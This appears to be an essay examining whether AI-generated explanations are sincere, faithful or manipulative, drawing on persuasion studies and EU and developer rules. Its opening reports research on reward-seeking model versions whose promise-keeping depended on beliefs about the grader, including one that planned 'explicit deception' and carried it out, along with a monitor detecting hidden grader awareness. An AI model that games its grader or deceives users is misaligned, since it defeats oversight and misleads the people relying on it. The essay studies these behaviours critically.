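In the right-hand column, the late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, but that honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. Kant's borrower likewise gives his word because it gets him the money. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the model described its plan as "explicit deception" in its reasoning and then carried it out.

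These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the researchers had planted the beliefs, so the percentages don't predict how often a released assistant would break a promise. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always have this effect. For a course project, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

The written reasoning does not always reveal an interest in graders either. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

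If the operator trained its model on users' thumbs-up ratings, the model would learn to write explanations that users like. Users like accurate explanations, but they can't see whether a stated reason produced the advice, so they would rate a convincing reason at least as highly as a faithful one.

### What sincerity could mean

A speaker is ordinarily called sincere if she believes what she says and intends to do what she promises. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, and so about whether a model can be sincere or lie.

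A less demanding definition avoids the dispute by counting a stated reason as the real one if the advice depended on it. Højmark and colleagues similarly define reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. The operator of the app could delete the cello from a user's profile and generate the message again. If the model still recommended ten minutes of exercises, now "because you want to open jars", the cello had probably affected only the wording. The test is imperfect because a recommendation based on two good reasons would stay the same if either one were removed.

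People would often fail this test too. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice. The shoppers presumably believed their explanations, so they were sincere, but the explanations were unfaithful. Something can also be faithful without being sincere, as a fuel gauge is when it correctly shows the level in the tank.

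A sincere speaker also takes responsibility for what she says. If a physiotherapist learns that a reason she has been giving patients is false, she stops giving it and may phone the ones she misled. A model can apologise to one user and repeat the false reason to the next, but its operator can investigate the claim, correct it for everyone and take responsibility for the harm. So a user who wants what she would get from a sincere physiotherapist needs both a faithful system and an honest company operating it.

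### What the user is owed

When a user asks why the app recommends ten minutes of exercises a day, three kinds of fact could answer her.

| Fact | An answer in this case | How someone could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The merits of the advice | Ten minutes a day restore lost movement | Medical evidence |
| The model's operative reason | The model copied the figure from her treatment plan, or followed an opinion she had expressed | Tests on the model |
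| The operator's purpose | The operator wants her to recover and earns money from each session | The operator's contracts and instructions |

She needs the merits to decide, so an app that gives advice should always be able to supply them. She is also owed the operator's purpose, at least when it affects how far she should rely on the advice, as the payments do.

The reason that actually led to the advice is harder to judge. A complete account of the model's calculations would be hard to produce and useless to her, but she is entitled not to be given a false one. "I recommend these exercises because you play the cello" contains two claims, that playing the cello is a reason to do the exercises and that it led to the recommendation. "These exercises restore the movement you need for the cello" contains only the first, which is the one a doctor could check for her.

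The model should also warn her about any influence on its advice that she would want to discount. Suppose she writes, "I'm sure a day off would do my wrist good," and the model agrees, adding a true remark about rest and recovery, when it would have recommended the session without her comment. She now thinks she has a second opinion, but the model has only repeated hers and added a medical reason. She could not tell this from the merits of the advice alone. If *Lie to Me* is right, models are also least likely to acknowledge this kind of influence.

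### A reason that the user can check

Someone could reply that none of this matters if the user can check the reason. A mathematical proof is equally good whether it comes from a friend, a rival or a computer. Kant's own test for conviction is whether a judgement's grounds hold for other people, which doesn't depend on how the speaker arrived at them. On this view, giving the user a reason they can check treats them as a rational person, whoever or whatever produced it.

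The reply works for a proof because everything the reader needs is on the page. It also works for some advice, since a user can try opening a jar before and after three weeks of exercises. But she can't check for herself that most wrists like hers stiffen without treatment, so she has to trust someone about that. Nor can she inspect the reasons the model left out, so the selection may be badly one-sided even if every reason she sees is correct.

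Training can make this worse. Højmark and colleagues point out that when the grader is flawed, a reward-seeking model pursues what looks correct over what is correct. A user who checks only some claims is a flawed grader. If her ratings trained the model, its answers could become very reliable on the points people check without becoming any more reliable on the rest.

A philosophical objection also comes from Klenk (2023), who holds in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that someone who discloses information for a purpose other than revealing good reasons is still manipulating people, even if it happens to reveal them. A defender of checkable reasons can answer that this does little harm when the reason is a single proof. But a user who gets advice every evening, like the user for whom jars happened to be the most relevant reason, can't count on the coincidence lasting.

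### Accurate disclosure used to steer people

Wang argued in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) that publishing accurate information about how a system works, an obvious remedy for unfaithful explanations, can itself manipulate people.

Wang's main example is the FICO score, which over 90 per cent of American lenders use to judge how likely people are to repay. Information about what goes into the score is public, so borrowers know that paying bills on time raises it. Wang thinks they gradually come to see the score's standards as natural and necessary, and stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair. They discipline themselves to fit it, and lenders profit from customers who are less likely to default. Wang concludes that transparency exploits people's vulnerabilities for the benefit of the more powerful party.

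Klenk agrees that transparency can be manipulative but rejects this explanation. People everywhere follow norms and tend to treat them as objective, and he sees no reason to call this a vulnerability when other universal traits, such as sociability, are not considered vulnerabilities. He also doubts that transparency makes borrowers worse off. If the scoring system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone explained it, and unfair systems seldom need transparency to persist. Wang would have to show that borrowers who knew less would have been more likely to demand a better system.

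This criticism is fair given the evidence, but Wang can still make a narrower claim. A company under pressure to change its system might publish a clear explanation to calm its critics, which would help preserve an arrangement that was in danger. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and Klenk presents no evidence against it.

Klenk holds that manipulators are indifferent to revealing reasons. He applies this view to disclosure by asking why an organisation chose a particular way of disclosing information, separately from why it decided to disclose anything. A company may believe that openness is morally right and still have to choose between a written explanation and a video. On Klenk's account, the company manipulates people if it chooses the video because viewers will like the company more, but not if it chooses the video because people will understand it better, even if the video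 is identical in both cases.

The operator of the physiotherapy app could face the same choice with its payments. Suppose it tests ten accurate ways of disclosing them and keeps the one after which the most users go on exercising. That might be "Your sessions help fund this free app." Nobody could accuse the operator of hiding the payments, but it would have chosen this disclosure because the wording stops users thinking about them. Klenk's account explains what is wrong with this better than Wang's does, because the operator need not be exploiting any special weakness in its users.

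Klenk's account is less convincing about disclosures that a company makes only because the law requires them. Klenk counts compliance among the motives that can make transparency manipulative. But a notice whose wording a regulator prescribed may tell users exactly what they need to know, and a company that publishes it reluctantly is hardly steering them.

A company's motives are also hard to identify, since its lawyers, designers and managers may have different ones. Klenk tentatively suggests that revealing reasons need not be the company's only or even main aim, provided that aim is robust enough that the company would have made the same choice in a range of other circumstances. Regulators could look for evidence of this robustness in the options a company rejected. If it rejected a disclosure because it led to fewer sessions, even though users understood it better, its aim of informing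 them was not robust.

### Explanations that adapt to the user

A user can question a conversational system about its explanation, which she can't do with a notice or a video. In *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) see real promise in systems that adapt their explanations to the user through this kind of exchange. A skilled user, including one with a "healthy distrust" of the system, can keep asking until she gets an explanation that is relevant and adequate for her. A cellist could reject the reason about jars and ask when she will be able to play.

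This seems to give her a chance to answer, which message C did not. But Alpsancar and Klenk point out that it takes considerable skill, whereas companies usually promise that AI will save people effort. They also warn that conversing with a humanlike system can make its explanations more persuasive, whether or not they are adequate.

A Kantian values the chance to answer because a good objection might change the speaker's mind. But an adaptive system can respond to every objection with another reason for the same recommendation. If the cellist says that jars don't interest her, it can mention stiffness, then the cello, then her independence in old age. Each reply would fit what she had just said, even if no objection could have changed the recommendation. The operator could test for this by giving the system objections that ought to succeed, such as a doctor's instruction to rest the wrist,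 and checking whether the advice changes or only the explanation does.

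## What AI explanations do to agreement, reliance and motivation

An app that answers every objection with another reason will probably persuade some users. Experiments can show how many it persuades and whether they are better off for it. Researchers have run a number of these experiments since 2019, mostly with advice about facts, food or politics, but they use similar names for quite different measures.

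| Outcome | What researchers can measure | What it would mean for the physiotherapy app's user |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Changes in belief, ratings of trust, or whether people follow advice | She believes the app when it says the exercises help |
| Correct reliance | Whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice | She does the exercises, but ignores a mistaken message to push through sharp pain |
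| Felt autonomy | Whether people say they acted willingly | She feels that exercising is her own choice |
| Lasting internalization | What people value and do later, without being asked | She still exercises after the messages stop |

An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and harm another. An explanation that is equally convincing whether the advice is right or wrong increases agreement but doesn't help people judge when to rely on the advice.

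### Empty reasons from software

In Langer's copying machine study, people granted a small favour as readily for an empty reason as for a real one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked whether empty reasons could also lead people to trust software. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and had them plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for her lunch.

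Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described how the app calculated calories and how certain it was, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, but nobody in the group without them did. The two groups with explanations also gave similar trust ratings, which were mostly higher than those of the group without.

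With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of four to none about 9 per cent of the time. The empty explanations also had some content. One of them promised "the best result" from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. Although that reason is empty, the promise gives someone planning a diet some grounds for choosing the salad. The four people who chose it in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother.

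Other experiments found that poor explanations reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier. Participants underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants got "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but did not reflect how the AI reached its answer. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who got no explanation.

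These results may differ because people can judge a picture or a pop song for themselves, but few can check a calorie calculation. If so, the app's user is more like the people planning meals, since she can't see how a wrist heals. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways for us to be sure.

Even a good explanation can raise trust too far. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with AI help and then rated their trust in the system. The average rating was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. This increase is good if the system deserves the extra trust, but trust ratings don't measure whether it does.

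### Telling good advice from bad

To rely on a system correctly, people have to trust its right answers more than its wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well explanations help people do this. In the experiments, 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now outdated.

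Steyvers and colleagues scored people's estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

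Further experiments varied the length and wording of the explanations. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. Longer explanations did not make them better at spotting errors (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

Wording helped more than length. Some explanations began "I am sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people's estimates were closer to the truth and that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A new experiment would be stronger evidence than this selection from existing data, but the finding is plausible and easy to act on.

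Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not their decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Presumably, doubting the model's answer to a physics question doesn't help someone who knows no physics choose a better one. A patient who learns that the app is unsure is better off, provided she can phone a physiotherapist.

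People can also be overconfident when they use retrieved passages instead of a model's explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanations or both. Even when they were wrong, their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was somewhat higher with retrieved passages than with explanations alone. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) also cites research in which people accepted an algorithm's recommendations without any explanation. So removing explanations would not by itself make people more careful.

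### Explanations for the wrong answer

The models that Steyvers and colleagues used made mistakes without being asked to give wrong answers. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that deliberately argued for the wrong answer. In the experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then received feedback from an AI and could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only a label saying that the headline was true or false, and others also saw an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

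According to a 2024 version of the paper, the researchers generated the explanations by having GPT-3, another outdated model, complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for both true and false headlines. After checking the results, they kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation had a smaller effect, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

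Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 points for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it doesn't show that lies are more convincing than the truth. If someone already rates a true headline 4 out of 5, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. Deceptive explanations therefore had more room to change ratings if people's first guesses were usually on the right side.

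People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone stops to question an obvious answer, were not detectably harder to fool. People were slightly more likely to believe a false headline with a deceptive explanation if they considered themselves knowledgeable about it.

Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot explanations that do not support their conclusions, because deceptive explanations with this flaw were 0.35 points less effective for false headlines. The evidence for this approach is thin. For true headlines, invalid explanations lowered belief by a similar amount, 0.31 points, though this was not statistically significant. Since a deceptive explanation of a true headline is meant to lower belief, this result, taken at face value, means the invalid explanations worked at least as well as the valid ones there.

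Message D falsely claims that ten minutes of exercises a day halves the risk of another fracture. The user can discover this only by looking it up or asking someone who knows. Logic would not help in any case, because if the claim were true, it would be an excellent reason to do the exercises.

### Persuasion by volume

A conversation gives a system room for many more reasons than a label or a notification does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They randomly assigned the model in each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. On average, each additional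 checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Approaches closer to what self-determination theorists recommend did less well. Fitting the argument to the person's own attitudes and background added only about 0.4 points. Instructions based on deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens sympathetically and draws out the other person's experiences, were less effective than the plain instruction to persuade. Self-determination theory concerns why people do things, not whether they agree with a housing policy, so these results do not refute it. But a company that optimised its system for agreement would have little reason to choose the considerate approach.

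The most persuasive instruction, to provide facts, also made models less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

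When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the false claims themselves do not seem to be what persuaded people. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model trying to fit 25 facts into a short conversation runs out of true ones that support its case. An operator could then unintentionally mislead its users just by rewarding whatever convinces them.

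*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. When the researchers then coached the debaters and made the AI write messages of about 50 words at human speed, its advantage disappeared.

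The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. They also made the AI slower and its messages shorter, so this comparison can't show which change mattered. Other results suggest the number of claims was important. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims.

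People hardly noticed the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up". They may not have had time to notice. Conversations in the first of these experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of 37 claims, and participants also had to write their own messages in that time. Each claim might meet the Kantian standard for address to reason, but nobody could assess all 37 at that pace.

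### When the facts are on the right side

Persuading people with facts can also make their beliefs more accurate. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and an AI replied with counterevidence. In the first of two experiments, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

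| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, on a scale of 0–100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI has instructions to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without facts, the AI relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, and lost most of its influence. This suggests that reasons can persuade people with strange beliefs.

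The third version resembles the disclosure test for message E, and most of the AI's influence remained in that version. But the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, and their estimate is compatible with disclosure having reduced the influence by up to six points. Participants also learned only that the AI wanted to persuade them. Learning that somebody earned money from their agreement might have put them off more.

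In Costello and colleagues' study, presenting the conversation with the AI as a debate did not detectably reduce its effect on belief either. A self-determination theorist might have expected the debate framing to make people resist. But the AI had the same instructions as in the standard version, and the study measured belief, which can change even when a person feels pressured.

In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's own evidence lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else. Tailored facts can therefore have most of the effect of a full conversation in one message, which is all that a notification allows.

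Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited 472 people in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 people after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them suspected a conspiracy. Discussing their theory with an AI lowered their belief in it by about 7 points more than discussing an unrelated topic, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts did. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI more often pointed out how little anyone knew and asked what evidence would support the theory, which suggests that admitting ignorance can also be persuasive.

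The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as effective as this one in both directions. Participants rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy theory.

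Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the AI remained about as good at arguing against the theories. This makes sense because the researchers' fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories as false, and there are few accurate arguments for a false theory. GPT-5.2, a later model, refused almost every request to promote one. People in these experiments did not filter out falsehoods for themselves, so the effect on their beliefs depended heavily on what the developer and the operator allowed the model to say.

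After the experiment, the researchers told participants in the promotion group that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after the first conversation, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

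Costello and colleagues could also have asked these participants how free they had felt, to test Curren and Ryan's prediction that people feel controlled once they discover a deception.

### Months later

Agreement often fades. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders and contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

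Changes in beliefs about conspiracies may last longer. In 2024, Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI lowered belief in well-known conspiracy theories, and that the change lasted for two months. The experiments on unfolding events also tested whether people would be less suspicious of the next event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on his property. Participants who had talked with the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. The conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on what people believed about an attack on a church in Michigan a few weeks later, although participants scored about 3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

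These people seem to have learned something they could use again, at least in the first case, which is better than agreement alone. But it is still not the kind of internalization that matters for the physiotherapy app, because a patient can stay convinced for months that wrist exercises work without doing any.

Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to that problem by measuring what people did. An AI (Claude Opus 4.6) and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves, which is a rationale for donating. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, while the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants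 another chance to donate.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rationale, because every version of the AI gave one when asking for money. It also doesn't show why people gave. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers for providing information about what donations achieve, but also for arousing emotion and making them expect to regret refusing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Still, someone who gives 21 pence to avoid feeling bad has introjected the request, and the charity would receive the same amount if that person had come to care about its work.

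A direct test of self-determination theory would need the dots-of-light design with an AI as the speaker. The AI could ask people to do wrist exercises, and researchers would record who kept doing them after the messages stopped. None of the AI experiments described here did this. They mainly measured beliefs, trust, choices and donations, and the wording changes they tested were meant to persuade people rather than leave them room to decide.

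The AI in the test would also need to recommend occasional exercises that a physiotherapist would rule out, so that the researchers could see whether people who felt freer were also better at refusing bad advice, or whether the AI's considerate manner made them less careful. If a rationale from an AI raises the value of a task as much as one from a person does, by about 0.33 of a standard deviation, the researchers would need around 145 people with a rationale and 145 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. That is far fewer people than the studies of political persuasion recruited, though the researchers would have to follow them for ten weeks.

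## Rules and designs for AI systems that give reasons

If the physiotherapy app has users in Europe, its operator must follow the EU's AI Act. The language model that writes the app's messages also comes with its developer's rules. These rules enforce parts of the four conditions for a respectful rationale, though nobody drafted them with Kant in mind. The conditions are that the speaker believes the reason, the reason bears on the choice, the speaker could disclose her purpose without defeating it, and the listener can answer and refuse.

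### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many other duties but not this prohibition.

According to *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if a system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they would not otherwise have done. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Nobody has to intend any of this, since a system can learn deceptive techniques because they improve its performance.

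The ban requires significant harm, so it doesn't cover most of what an exercise app is likely to do. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. A Kantian would find this a strange reason to tolerate subliminal influence on adults. By the same reasoning, message D, with its lie about fractures, probably falls outside the ban as long as the exercises do users good. The ban would cover a well-being chatbot that led users to exercise without rest or water if serious health problems were a foreseeable result.

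The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. A persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it explains its objectives, gives accurate information and helps people evaluate what they are told. Message E is accurate but doesn't mention the operator's payments, so it does not fit this description. It remains lawful under Article 5 because it does no significant harm. Many other messages will also be neither persuasion as the Commission describes it nor manipulation that the Act forbids.

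Consumer law covers part of the gap. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm, and the Commission cites a ruling by the EU Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. This could apply to some reasons that are true but selectively chosen. However, the directive protects "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something, and a decision to do ten minutes of wrist exercises at home probably would not count.

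The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

### A right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation after an AI system has contributed to a decision about them. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the organisation that made the decision must explain what role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

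A suggestion to do wrist exercises is not such a decision. But if the operator told a health insurer about the user's missed sessions, and the insurer used a high-risk AI system to raise her premium, Article 86 would give her a right to an explanation from the insurer, though not from the app.

Sources disagree on whether she could do so today. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, therefore holds that the right already applies, although companies do not yet have to keep the records that could support an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that the right's practical reach is tied to the December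 2027 date.

There is considerable support for the second reading. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk. The amending law also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date, unless the design of those systems changes significantly. Operators include organisations that only use a system. Taken literally, the exemption would let an insurer keep using a system it bought in 2026 without ever having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though courts may read the exemption more narrowly.

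For now, data protection law may be more useful to her. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a credit check, the Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied, which comes close to requiring a faithful explanation.

People also disagree about what a good explanation should contain. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations that enable people to challenge a decision (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that technical methods of explanation are inadequate, and that the law needs a broader idea of explanation and AI that is "justifiable". A justification would help the user judge whether her premium was fair, but she would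 still need to know how the insurer arrived at it, in case it had used someone else's records.

Even an honest insurer might find it hard to say what caused an outcome. Mahale simulated a simple chain in which one step retrieved information and a later step acted on it, and compared two ways of identifying the cause. The first method selects the step where the outcome became inevitable, which was the later step in all 60 runs. The second selects the step whose own action made the most difference, which was the retrieval step in 52 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, so an insurer would have to tell the user which method it had used.

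### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for their models

AI developers also set rules for how their models may influence people, and these rules apply to everyday conversations that are unlikely to cause anyone significant harm. In January 2026, Anthropic published its current framework for its Claude models, which it uses in training, in a post called *Claude's new constitution*. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the framework, and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

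Under the constitution, Claude should influence people through evidence and sound argument, and appeal to their emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not create false impressions through selective framing or statements that are only technically true. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. Companies that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not turn it against their users.

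The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbid the assistant to steer users to pursue an agenda of its own. They count selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering, and treat deliberately withholding information as a kind of lying if the information would materially change what the user believes.

| Kantian condition | European law | Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules |
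|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes the reason | Bans deceptive techniques that are likely to do significant harm; consumer law covers some lesser cases | Both prohibit lying to users |
| The reason bears on the choice | Restricts techniques that seriously impair a decision, but does not require the most relevant reason | Anthropic requires emotional appeals to be relevant; OpenAI warns against selective emphasis |
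| The speaker could disclose her purpose | Openness about objectives is a mark of lawful persuasion, but Article 5 does not require it of every message | Anthropic treats discomfort about disclosure as a warning; both let businesses keep some instructions confidential |
| The listener can answer and refuse | Article 86 may help people challenge some decisions after the fact | Both ask the model to respect users' choices, but neither can make a business act on objections |

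The company rules come closer than European law to prohibiting true but selectively chosen reasons, but they govern only what the model does. Suppose the operator asks a model for 20 true, relevant messages about wrist exercises, and the model writes them in good faith. A separate program then sends each message to a thousand users and keeps the one that leads to the most sessions. None of the messages breaks the model's rules, because the selection happens afterwards, in software the model does not control.

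### Designing the program that chooses

Klenk's research agenda for generative AI suits this problem better because it covers the whole application. Klenk wants designers to work out how to recognise manipulation, how to keep it out of an application, and when and why it is wrong. They would first reason about what "manipulation" means, consult the people affected, and then turn the results into technical requirements, repeating these stages until the requirements were concrete enough to implement.

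Klenk focuses mostly on how to define manipulation because the definition determines what engineers build. A designer who thinks manipulation is always hidden might only add a notice explaining what the system is doing. In one of Klenk's examples, a digital health assistant looks at a user's purchases and tells her she should be ashamed of ordering a meal. A notice would do little there because the pressure is already obvious.

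Software that screens messages for manipulative wording would not be enough either. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint, so a filter would also need to know why someone used those words. A filter that checks only wording would have no reason to stop message E.

If Klenk is right that manipulators are indifferent to revealing reasons, the requirement should apply to how the system picks a message. The operator could have its program rank true reasons by their relevance to the user and store the ranking with every message for an auditor to check. Physiotherapists would have to spend time checking the relevance scores, and the operator might lose sessions, at least at first, as in the example of the cellist. Klenk leaves open how designers should balance such losses against avoiding manipulation.

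### Asking before telling

Other designs change what the user has to do. In 2023, Danry and colleagues tested explanations phrased as questions. They asked 204 people to judge whether short statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation of why the reasoning was or wasn't valid, and others got the same information as a question. Those who got questions were better at spotting flawed reasoning than either of the other groups.

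A user might tell the app that resting must be good for her wrist because it aches less after a day off. The app could explain the mistake, or it could ask, "If your wrist aches less after a day off, does it follow that resting will bring back its movement?" If it asks, she has to do the last step of the reasoning herself, which takes more effort than reading an answer and would become tiresome every evening.

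The AI in the experiment was always right, so the result does not show what happens when a system asks a misleading question. Questions can also steer people. For example, "Don't you want to play the cello again?" uses guilt, as message B does.

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a bigger change, which he called evaluative AI. The person names the options she is considering, and the system gives her evidence for and against each one without recommending any. For the app's user, the options might be ten minutes of exercises, five minutes or a night off. She would see how each would affect her wrist and what its drawbacks are, and she could add an option the app hadn't listed.

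Thao Le, Miller and two colleagues tested a version of this in 2024. People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it gave them evidence for and against than when it gave them a recommendation. But they were also slightly more likely to reject correct help. For a patient, that could mean skipping an exercise she needed.

The design also gives her much more to read. With three options, and one point for and one against each, she would read six statements a day instead of the one reason in message E. Over ten weeks of daily messages, she would read 420 statements, most of them repeats. The app could instead show her the comparison when she starts her plan, and again when the plan or her symptoms change.

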